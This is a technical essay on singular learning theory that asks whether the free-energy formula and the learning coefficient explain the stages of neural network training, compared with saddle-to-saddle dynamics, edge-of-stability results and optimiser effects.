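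The estimate of λ fell during three stages of training, two of them in the regression model, whose performance on typical inputs kept improving. If the later solution has both lower loss and lower λ, the posterior should give it more probability at every sample size. In that case there is no critical sample size, unless constants make the earlier solution more probable when data are scarce. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall came from weights in the normalisation layers going to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. They describe a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem.

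### A solution that appears and then vanishes

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the free energy formula predicts how the path of training changes with the data. Each input sequence contains up to 16 examples of a linear rule, y = t·x plus noise, and the network must predict the next y. The vector t comes from a fixed set of M vectors. The network can memorise the set and work out which vector applies, or it can use ridge regression, a general method that estimates any t from the examples.

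Memorising always gives a lower loss than ridge regression, but the advantage shrinks as M grows, while storing more vectors should raise λ. For small M, memorising has both lower loss and lower λ, so the formula predicts that training should go straight to memorising. For intermediate M, training should first approach ridge regression and later switch to memorising. For large M, it should stay with ridge regression for a very long time.

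Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters at many values of M and found all three patterns. Networks with M between 16 and 128 moved toward ridge regression and then away from it. Those with M of 362 or more reached ridge regression and stayed there. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the temporary solutions began to appear.

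The λ estimates could have contradicted the explanation, so their partial agreement with it is stronger evidence than a staircase alone. The agreement is only partial because λ for the memorising networks stopped rising once M exceeded 32. Carroll and colleagues also measured λ only in fully trained networks. Their value for ridge regression therefore comes from networks trained with large M, and the temporary solution may have a different value.

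The theory also predicts that every network with finite M will eventually memorise, but those with large M never did. The critical sample size may be too large to reach. If memorising raises λ by 50 and lowers the loss by 0.001, the critical size is about 670,000 examples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.0001, the critical size is about eight million. The result could also be explained by limited capacity, by networks losing the ability to learn late in training, or by a real difference between SGD and the posterior. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion.

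### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards by replacing the loss with the regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The critical sample size then satisfies n/log n = (λ difference)/(regret difference), where n is the number of episodes the agent has learned from. The main theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position, which holds, for example, if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy.

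A network was trained to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and at a random place in the rest. Many agents passed through three policies. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret fell at each change, and the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329.

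Some agents skipped the middle policy. According to the formula, the posterior favours that policy at some sample size only if the first transition reduces regret more per unit of λ than the second. With these estimates, the first must reduce regret by at least about half as much as the second. Agents always skipped the middle policy when each extra step reduced the reward by only 1% and the cheese was at a random place in 60% or 70% of episodes. A small penalty for delay reduces the benefit of the first transition, so the skipping fits the formula. But it also weakens the gradient toward the middle policy, so the skipping fits a gradient-based explanation too.

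Murfet is a co-author of all three studies, and none of them compares training with samples from the whole posterior.

### The same staircase without a posterior

Gradient descent produces such staircases in deep linear networks without any noise. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for these networks in 2013. Suppose a two-layer network must learn a pattern of strength s, and w is the strength it has learned so far. If the layers start balanced and the patterns don't interact, then

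dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

Near zero, w grows exponentially at rate 2s, but it starts so small that the loss hardly changes at first. If two patterns have strengths s = 3 and s = 1 and both start at w = 0.000001, the network has learned half of the first pattern at time 2.5 and half of the second at time 6.9. The loss stays near 5, falls to about 0.5, stays there, and then falls to zero.

At each plateau the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Arthur Jacot and colleagues called this sequence saddle-to-saddle dynamics in 2021. Each drop raises the rank of the network's matrix, so the network becomes more complex as its loss falls. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of one over the scale of the initial weights, while the time taken to move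 to the next saddle doesn't depend on that scale. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* found that batch noise delays the steps but doesn't change their order.

Chen and colleagues think this work supports their account. Theorists of linear networks usually define complexity separately for each kind of data, and λ could provide a general measure. Under both explanations, training slows near critical points of the loss, so plateaus alone can't distinguish them.

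### Observations that would separate them

The saddle and free-energy explanations differ in what sets the length of a plateau. In the two-pattern example, starting at 0.001 instead of 0.000001 halves the time until the network learns the second pattern, from 6.9 to 3.5. The critical sample size depends on the losses, the values of λ and the prior, but not on the starting weights. If the distribution of starting weights were treated as the prior, the same change in starting scale would reduce the prior's penalty on large weights about a thousandfold, far more than it shortens the plateau. A plateau whose length changes with the logarithm of the starting scale is therefore evidence for the saddle explanation.

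The SGD runs near a 4-gon all used 1,000 examples, so the Bayesian explanation has to treat training time as a stand-in for sample size. Changing the number of training examples tests the explanation more directly. In the toy model, the posterior favours the 5-gon at 450 examples and the 6-gon at 1,000. If SGD followed the posterior, long runs should end mostly at the 5-gon on small datasets and at the 6-gon on large ones. If the end points did not depend on the number of examples, the free energy would not determine the paths SGD follows.

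Changing the optimiser also separates the explanations, because it leaves the loss surface and every λ unchanged. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks, spectral gradient descent, which makes the update the same size in every direction, learns all patterns at the same rate, so the tendency to learn strong patterns first disappears. In these networks, the order of learning comes from the optimiser's dynamics, not from λ.

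Experiments on linear networks can't test whether SGD orders its transitions by loss saved per unit of λ, because the strongest pattern both saves the most loss and grows fastest. Experiments on nonlinear networks can, as the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon illustrates. Saddle-to-saddle theory is less developed for nonlinear networks, although *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extend it in that direction. Both the saddle-to-saddle and Bayesian explanations have trouble with the stages in which λ falls, because networks only become more complex in the linear theory and in the typical Bayesian transition.

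## Can an equilibrium theory apply to training that stops early or sees each example once?

The free energy formula describes the posterior after n examples, once the distribution has settled. Applying it to a training curve means treating training steps as if they were examples. Large language models typically go through most of their training data about once, and their developers stop while the loss is still falling. To apply the theory to such a run, one needs a reason to expect the run to resemble a series of settled posteriors.

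### Training steps as a sample size

In some respects, single-pass training is closer to the theory than training repeatedly on the same data. Every batch is new, so its gradient is on average the gradient of the population loss, whose geometry determines λ. The number of examples the network has seen also grows with every step, as n does in the theory.

A Bayesian can also learn in one pass, by predicting each example before updating on it. The log-losses of these predictions add up to the free energy, by the product rule of probability. If the excess loss on the i-th example is about λ/i, the total over n examples is about λ log n, which is the second term of the free energy formula. The formula therefore predicts a single-pass training curve, but for a Bayesian learner rather than for SGD.

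SGD would follow this curve if each step did the work of a Bayesian update. This happens exactly when the task is to estimate an average. With a flat prior, the posterior mean after n examples is their average, and the n-th example x changes it by

w ← w + (x − w)/n

Adding the nth example x to a running average w is an SGD step on the loss ½(w − x)² with a learning rate of 1/n. If the rate is instead held at 0.01, older examples gradually lose their influence, and the spread of w across many runs settles at the spread of an average of 199 examples. Lowering the rate to 0.001 raises this number to 1,999. In this model, the learning rate sets the effective sample size, and the number of steps matters only until the spread settles.

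With many weights, SGD has several effective sample sizes at once. In linear regression, the effective sample size in a direction of curvature a is 2/(ηa) − 1, where η is the learning rate. Matching Bayes' rule would require a step of size 1/(na) in each direction, so the flattest directions would need the largest steps, and the formula is undefined where the curvature is zero.

Repeated passes need a different comparison, because steps can at best stand in for n while the data are new. Hoogland and colleagues point out that β always multiplies n, so β = 2 amounts to updating twice on each example. A Bayesian who made that mistake would hold a colder posterior on the same n examples, not the posterior for 2n different ones. That posterior would concentrate on weights that fit the training set, including its noise.

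### More degeneracy, slower descent

Even with fresh data and no noise, gradient descent treats degenerate directions differently from the posterior. Suppose the excess loss is w²ᵏ, for a whole number k. The learning coefficient λ is 1/(2k), and the posterior's mean excess loss after n examples is λ/n. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, follows dw/dt = −2k·w²ᵏ⁻¹. From w = 1, its loss at time t is

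(1 + 4k(k − 1)t)^(−k/(k − 1))

for k above 1, and e^(−4t) for k = 1. The table compares the posterior after 10,000 examples with gradient flow at time 100, which corresponds to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Excess loss | λ | Posterior's mean excess loss (millionths) | Gradient flow's loss (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ½ | 50 | practically 0 |
| w⁴ | ¼ | 25 | 1.6 |
| w⁶ | 1/6 | 17 | 8.5 |
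| w⁸ | 1/8 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The order is reversed because a flatter valley floor contains more low-loss weights, which lowers the posterior's average loss, but also gives gradient descent a smaller slope to follow.

Because of this reversal, no fixed rule can convert training time into a sample size. One could choose the n at which the posterior's mean excess loss equals the loss that gradient flow has reached. At time 3, this n is about 81,000 for w² and 156 for w⁴. A network has both kinds of direction. For the loss u² + w⁴, the posterior always has two-thirds of its excess loss in u, but gradient flow from u = w = 1 has more than 99% of its remaining loss in w by time 3.

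When training stops early, much of the remaining loss may come from degenerate directions, which would contribute the least loss under the posterior. Noise of constant strength would eventually bring each direction's share of the loss to what it would be under the posterior. Batch noise may not, because it can vanish along with the gradient near degenerate points.

### Estimating λ where there is no minimum

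Stopping early also makes λ harder to measure. The definition from Lau and colleagues compares each weight's loss with the loss at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not minima. One can still compute the estimate, because it requires only the checkpoint's loss and the average loss over nearby sampled weights. If the sampler finds weights whose loss is Δ lower than the checkpoint's, the estimate falls by about nβΔ. With nβ at 72,000, a difference of 0.001 lowers the estimate by about 72.

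The estimate becomes negative if the loss falls by more than the spread of the draws raises it. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative value as a sign that the sampler visited a significant volume of weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and that the checkpoint is therefore not a minimum.

The pull toward the checkpoint limits how far the sampler can descend. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works this out for a loss that is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature. In the notation used so far, the estimate is

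λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

where γ is the strength of the pull. With nβ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −1 for γ = 100 and −100 for γ = 1. Neither number says anything about degeneracy, since the surface is the same in both cases.

Cai also trained five small networks on handwritten digits for 100 passes through the data and sampled around their checkpoints. The first three rows of the table use the same samples and differ only in the loss subtracted from the average.

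| Loss subtracted from the average | Pass 1 | Pass 40 | Pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint (the usual choice) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss the sampler met | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss the sampler met at the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| None (estimate from the variance of the loss) | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The usual estimate rises throughout, and the next two fall throughout. A rising curve can therefore come from a slope that levels off during training or from a network that becomes more complex. This weakens the evidence from curves in which λ rises as the loss falls, at least where the early checkpoints were far from a minimum.

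The last row uses a method that Toru Imai proposed in 2019. At a true minimum, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss over the draws also approaches λ, and the variance doesn't depend on any reference loss. Cai adds a correction that removes the variance from computing the loss on random batches, which made up 77.5% of the total at pass 40. But a slope still affects the result. On Cai's plain slope, this method gives the same number as the usual estimator with the opposite sign. The late rise in the last row appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and pull strength. When Cai subtracted the part of the loss that a straight slope explains, only 3 still showed it.

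Hoogland and colleagues used a much smaller nβ for their transformers, about 22 for the language model, to make sampling easier. This also reduced the problem, because the slope's contribution grows with the square of nβ. For the same slope and pull, the contribution is about ten million times smaller at 22 than at 72,000. The smaller nβ also makes the measurement coarser, so it mostly registers differences in loss of about 0.05 or more. With a strong enough pull, their estimates were stable throughout training. They call it an open problem why the method works away from minima, and speculate that it measures the coefficient of a different function that has a critical point at the current weights.

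### How strong should the pull be?

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets the pull so that the draws cover the minimum's volume but exclude nearby minima. Hoogland and colleagues make the pull as weak as possible without letting the sampler escape to better solutions. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, when the sampler is less stable, so they also checked their settings on earlier checkpoints.

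In theory, widening the neighbourhood can only lower λ or leave it unchanged because, as Hennick and De Baerdemacker note, the coefficient of a region is the lowest of the local coefficients within it. Estimates often rise instead, because a weaker pull lets the sampler reach the walls of shallow valleys, and those directions then add to the estimate. In Cai's networks, widening the neighbourhood eightfold raised the variance estimate at pass 40 from 65 to 840. An estimate of λ therefore means little without its pull strength, and comparisons between checkpoints are reliable only if the checkpoints rank in the same order at several strengths.

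### How accurate are the samplers at true minima?

The sampler can fail even at a true minimum. Suppose the loss is w⁴ and each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.04w² before adding noise. From w = 1, the weight shrinks slowly. From w = 8, it jumps to about −12.5, then to about 65, and keeps growing. The gradient of a degenerate loss can grow faster than the distance from the minimum, so one unlucky noise draw can make the run diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that plain Langevin sampling diverges whenever the gradient grows this fast.

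Their 2025 benchmark on deep linear networks compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. It tested the most degenerate minima in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and less degenerate ones in networks of up to about 10,000, where the true λ could still be calculated. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like version, stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. They also ordered pairs of networks correctly more often, and the order matters more than the absolute values when tracking λ over training. But they systematically overestimated λ at the less degenerate minima.

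Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to see. If the step size is too large, it returns estimates far above the maximum possible value of d/2, or no number at all. Plain SGLD can return a wrong estimate that looks plausible. They repeated the comparison on the attention heads of a four-layer language model during training. Only RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves, but nobody knows the true values for these heads.

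Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed the weights in their benchmark to compute the target function, so all the minima were exact. The benchmark therefore supports estimates at the end of a thorough training run more than estimates from the middle of one. Furman and Lau had earlier compared plain SGLD with a sampler that uses gradients on all the data, in a small ReLU network. The two samplers agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, but this test was also run at the weights that had generated the data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* treats every checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model", which goes beyond what either test covers.

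### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob objects that the free energy formula may not describe real networks even when the learner is Bayesian. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the formula becomes correct for any fixed network as the number of training examples n goes to infinity. But real networks have so many parameters that guaranteeing the formula's prediction could take a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count. He calls the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

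Estimates of λ can converge slowly as nβ grows, even with only two parameters. For the cross-shaped loss u²v², λ is ½, but Cai calculates that a perfect sampler would return 0.43 at nβ = 10,000, with a pull that allows the weights to spread by about 2. By Cai's formula, reaching 0.49 would require nβ of about 10⁴¹.

Vaintrob also argues that the singularity must be exact. The theorem depends on the geometry of the loss at values arbitrarily close to its minimum, where almost any small change to the loss removes all degeneracy except what the architecture's symmetries guarantee. For example, adding 0.001w² to the loss w⁴ raises λ from ¼ to ½. Most networks approximate their targets slightly imperfectly, and they could lose their low λ in the same way.

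A defender can reply that approximate degeneracy is enough, because a finite dataset can't resolve the small terms that break exact degeneracy. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², n times the posterior's mean excess loss is about 0.27 at n = 10,000, 0.37 at a million and 0.50 at ten billion. At n = 10,000, the posterior behaves almost as if λ were ¼, although the true value is ½. The relevant volume for a real dataset is the volume at the loss scale that the dataset can resolve, and a sampler run at that scale measures it.

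I find no fault with this reply as a defence of the measurements, and Vaintrob accepts much of it.

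## Do the step-size limit and the choice of optimiser outweigh the geometry?

The Bayesian posterior gives a steep valley in the loss less probability than a wide one, but still more than zero. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate cannot stay in a valley steeper than a certain limit. That limit depends on the learning rate, which does not appear in the free energy formula. Networks reach the limit in ordinary training.

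### The limit on a quadratic

On the loss ½aw², a step of gradient descent with learning rate η and no batch noise multiplies w by 1 − ηa. This factor lies between −1 and 1 when the curvature a is below 2/η, so w shrinks. Above that limit, the factor is below −1, and each step takes w across the minimum to a point further away. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Over 50 steps, w shrinks to 0.5% of its starting value if a is 19, and grows 117-fold if a is 21.

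With many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpness (the largest curvature) determines whether gradient descent is stable. Standard momentum with coefficient m raises the limit to (2 + 2m)/η, almost double the limit without momentum when m = 0.9.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks during full-batch training. The sharpness kept rising until it reached about 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. From then on, the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They found this in eleven small image classifiers, with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss, and in a Transformer trained on text and deep linear networks.

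Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with steps so small that it followed the smooth downhill path, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would take a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network trained in 329 steps, but the limit at that rate is a sharpness of 12.5. Gradient descent therefore cannot follow the smooth path to its end at practical learning rates.

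In another experiment, the learning rate was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit, which is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding it down.

The sharpness doesn't always rise to 2/η and stay there. With cross-entropy loss, it usually drops at the end of training. Networks sharpen less when they are very wide, shallow, or trained on easy tasks. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η.

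### Why training does not diverge

On an exactly quadratic loss, training would diverge after crossing the limit. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why networks don't. The curvature of a network's loss varies. Suppose the loss contains a term ½s(z)u², where u is the displacement across a valley and s(z) is the valley's curvature at position z along it. The slope in the z direction is ½u²s′(z), so a step downhill moves z toward lower curvature, whichever side of the valley the weights are on. The same force moved Larsson's particle toward the wider parts of a valley, although in that case random noise, rather than the instability, caused the displacement up the walls.

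Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the simplified version of their theory, each step changes u and y as follows:

u → −(1 + ηy)u

y → y + η(α − βu²/2)

Here α is the rate at which reducing the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. The sharpness first rises past the limit. The oscillation u then grows, and once u² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. When the sharpness is below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle can start again. The two effects balance at y = 0, so gradient descent approximately minimises the loss subject to the sharpness being at most 2/η.

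Damian and colleagues compared the full version of these equations with the training of a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer. The equations predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, while the path without the constraint steadily diverged from real training. Their theorem covers a limited number of steps, with only one direction at the step-size limit. It also assumes, without explanation, that the sharpness tends to rise.

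Usually several directions reach the limit, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by averaging the oscillations out. With one direction at the limit, the averaged path follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the variance of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² keeps S at exactly 2/η, so the theory has nothing to fit. The resulting motion is ordinary descent with the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness taken out.

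They tested these "central flows" on six architectures, including a Vision Transformer and a Mamba sequence model, using small sets of photographs and a sorting task. The flow stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training and predicted the size of the oscillations. It was less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy loss. The derivation is informal, and the experiments are small because the flow takes a lot of computation.

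The learning rate sets the speed of this flow and determines which region of parameter space training can reach. Raising the temperature of a posterior does neither, because it changes the relative weight of parameters without ruling any out.

### A curve of minima with the same λ

For example, the minima of the loss ½(xy − 1)² form the curve xy = 1, and label noise moves SGD along it. The Hessian at each minimum has only one nonzero eigenvalue, x² + y², so λ is ½ and the multiplicity is 1 all along the curve. The terms nLₙ, λ log n and log log n are therefore the same at every minimum and cannot be used to rank them.

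Gradient descent can settle only where x² + y² is below 2/η. At (4, 0.25) this sum is 16.06, so the minimum is unstable for learning rates above about 0.125. If a run with a learning rate of 0.15 starts right beside it, at (4, 0.26), the product xy swings above and below 1 by growing amounts, and the loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 2.5 by the thirteenth step. The oscillation then lowers the sharpness and dies out. The run settles near (3.1, 0.32), where x² + y² is 9.7.

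That is well below the limit of 13.3. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that simple models such as matrix factorisation often end training well below the limit, whereas deep networks end just below it. They constructed a simple function whose training does end just below the limit, and analysed it rigorously. The xy example therefore shows how the limit rules out minima, but not why deep networks end just below it.

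The posterior distinguishes between these minima only through its bounded remainder. With a flat prior, a short stretch of the curve at (4, 0.25) gets about 35% as much posterior probability as an equally long stretch at (1, 1). A standard normal prior also penalises the larger weights, which lowers the ratio to about 1/3,200.

The posterior and the step-size limit both favour the flatter part of the curve, but only the limit depends on the learning rate. With a standard normal prior and plenty of data, about an eighth of the posterior lies near minima where x² + y² is above 4, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 cannot settle at any of these minima. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20 and excludes almost none of the posterior.

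λ and the step-size limit can also favour different solutions, because λ does not depend on how sharply the loss curves in a direction, and the limit does not depend on how many directions are curved. Suppose a model has ten weights. One solution has a single curved direction, with curvature 1,000, and another solution of equal loss has ten, each with curvature 1. Their λ values are ½ and 5. With 10,000 examples and a flat prior over a range of length one for each weight, the posterior favours the first solution by more than a trillion to one. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at the second solution but not at the first.

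Nobody has shown how often the step-size limit and λ favour different solutions in trained networks. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates of λ at higher learning rates, which suggests that the limit and λ often favour the same solutions, although their estimator partly measures curvature.

### Small batches tighten the limit

Curvature differs from one small batch to the next, and this alone can make a valley unstable. Suppose a weight w has loss ½hw² on each batch, where h is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The average curvature is 10. At a learning rate of 0.15, the stability limit on curvature is 13.3, so full-batch descent halves the size of w at every step. SGD leaves w unchanged when h is 0 and multiplies it by −2 when h is 20, so the size of w grows.

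Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure that captures this effect. For each batch, they take the curvature of that batch's own loss in the direction of its own gradient g:

Batch Sharpness = average of gᵀHg / average of ‖g‖²

where H is the Hessian of the batch's loss. In the example, Batch Sharpness is 20, which is above the limit of 13.3 even though the ordinary sharpness is 10. It equals the limit at a learning rate of 0.1, and there SGD multiplies w by 1 or −1.

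They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there for every batch size. The ordinary sharpness settled at a lower value, which fell further with smaller batches. When they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training, the loss spiked, although the ordinary sharpness was below 2/η under both the old and new settings. So the ordinary sharpness did not determine whether training was stable.

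Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent did not reproduce SGD's low sharpness. Randomly reweighting the training examples did, because it also changes the curvature from step to step. This is a problem for the Langevin picture of SGD, in which noise affects the gradient but not the curvature. It need not conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that Gaussian noise of the right covariance recovers SGD's test accuracy, since two networks can have equal accuracy and different sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano experimented only on image classification and did not test momentum or Adam.

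Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, estimate how far below the limit the ordinary sharpness settles. They add batch noise to the equations for u and y. Noise enlarges the oscillation at every step, so the sharpness has to sit below 2/η for the oscillation to stay bounded. The balance gives a gap of

ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

where σᵤ² is the variance of the noise along the sharpest direction. They report quantitative agreement with measurements on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

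If α and β stayed fixed, the gap would be proportional to 1/B for batch sizes B that are small compared with the dataset. Andreyev and Beneventano looked for such a power law and found none. They also found that the final sharpness depends on the path that training took. These findings are compatible with the formula if α and β change with the batch size during training, but then the formula predicts the gap only after α and β have been measured.

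### Other optimisers on the same loss

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns. They want researchers to design optimisers, as well as architectures, to produce solutions with particular properties. It is a position paper, so the evidence for its premise has to come from experiments and calculations elsewhere.

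RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. Cohen and colleagues show that its step-size limit applies to an "effective sharpness", computed after rescaling each direction by its step size, and that this quantity hovers around 2. When they trained a Mamba model with a simplified version of RMSProp that uses one step size for all weights, the effective sharpness stayed at the limit while the ordinary sharpness varied freely.

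In the xy example, let pₓ and p_y be the step sizes for the two weights. A minimum is stable if

pₓy² + p_yx² < 2

With pₓ = 1 and p_y = 0.1, the left side is 1.66 at (4, 0.25) and about 16 at (0.25, 4). An optimiser with these fixed step sizes can settle at the first minimum but not at its mirror image, although swapping x and y leaves the loss unchanged.

RMSProp adjusts its step sizes during training. In the limit of a large learning rate, the formula from Cohen and colleagues gives step sizes at (4, 0.25) of about 1.88 for x and 0.12 for y, which make the effective sharpness exactly 2. RMSProp can therefore adapt to this minimum, whereas plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.15 must leave it.

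But it doesn't stay there. If the running average also has a short memory, the theory predicts a continuing pull toward smaller values of (|x| + |y|)², and hence toward (1, 1). Plain gradient descent stops as soon as it reaches a stable minimum, as it did near (3.1, 0.32). The averaging argument becomes unreliable when the memory is very short, so the predicted pull is not a theorem and needs to be tested.

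The pull toward low curvature also speeds up training with RMSProp. When Cohen and colleagues removed it from the RMSProp flow, the path went into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and training took longer.

Measured differences between optimisers are easy to find, though their size depends on the task. In the function counts on handwritten digits, changing only the optimiser changed the average test error by more than a factor of two. The optimiser also affects the order in which deep linear networks learn patterns, but this would change the final solution only if training stopped early or the patterns competed.

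### Training without batch noise

*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) tested whether good optimisers need batch noise to find solutions that generalise, by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the gradient computed on all the data. The table gives test accuracies for training on the original photographs and on a fixed set ten times larger.

| Training set | Method | Steps | Test accuracy |
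|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD, standard settings | 117,000 | 84.32% |
| Original | SGD, tuned settings | 117,000 | 90.07% |
| Original | Full batch, with gradient clipping and a regulariser | 3,000 | 89.17% |
| Ten times larger | SGD | 117,000 | 95.20% |
| Ten times larger | Full batch, longer training only | 3,000 | 88.44% |
| Ten times larger | Full batch, with gradient clipping and a regulariser | 3,000 | 95.11% |

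A full-batch ResNet-18 reached 95.67% with random changes to the images during training. Those changes still add randomness, but the runs on fixed datasets in the table have none. Their results show that batch noise isn't necessary for good generalisation on this benchmark.

In the fifth row, longer full-batch training without the other changes was almost seven percentage points worse than SGD, so something had to replace the noise. Li and colleagues' noiseless runs also fell well short of SGD. Batch noise is therefore one of several ways to reach good solutions, and the explanation of generalisation can't rest on SGD's resemblance to a Langevin sampler.

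This result supports the Bayesian account in one respect. If methods with and without noise find equally good solutions, the architecture and the data may largely determine how good the solution is, as the volume hypothesis claims. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the solutions have the same λ or make the same mistakes.

### Is the optimiser's choice still a matter of geometry?

A defender of the theory can reply that an optimiser only chooses among options that the geometry fixes. In the xy example, the loss determines the curve of minima and the sharpness at each point on it. The sharpness and the learning rate together determine which minima are stable. The reply holds for the geometry claim, since a researcher can measure λ or the curvature at an end point without knowing how training reached it.

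The relevant geometry is the curvature, which λ leaves out by design, so this doesn't support the claim about where training ends. The loss function and the final learning rate don't always determine the endpoint either. When Andreyev and Beneventano reduced the learning rate during training, the sharpness rose but settled at a lower value than in runs that had the same loss function and used the same final rate from the start.

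Another reply is to treat the optimiser as a change of metric (how distances between weights are measured) or a change of prior. This is exact for a constant preconditioner (a matrix that rescales the gradient). If the step sizes for weights x and y are fixed at pₓ and p_y, dividing each weight by the square root of its step size turns the method into plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. In the linear model with output w₁ + w₂, each trained network was an exact posterior sample when the starting variances were proportional to the learning rates.

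Adaptive optimisers fit this reading less well, because their step sizes depend on past gradients, so two runs can pass through the same weights with different step sizes. Cohen and colleagues found that, some time after RMSProp reached the step-size limit, its step sizes came close to values that depend only on the current weights. From then on, the step sizes can be treated as defining a metric that varies with the weights. But the pull toward low curvature remains, and its strength depends on the learning rate.

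A prior that is zero wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η would encode the step-size limit, but it would depend on the training data, because sharpness is computed from the training loss, and it would change with the learning rate. Gradient descent also doesn't sample the permitted region in proportion to volume. In the xy example, it stops at the first stable minimum it reaches.

Even when a smooth metric or prior does describe the optimiser, it leaves λ unchanged. The optimiser then affects only the bounded remainder of the free energy, which is the only term that differs between minima in the xy example.
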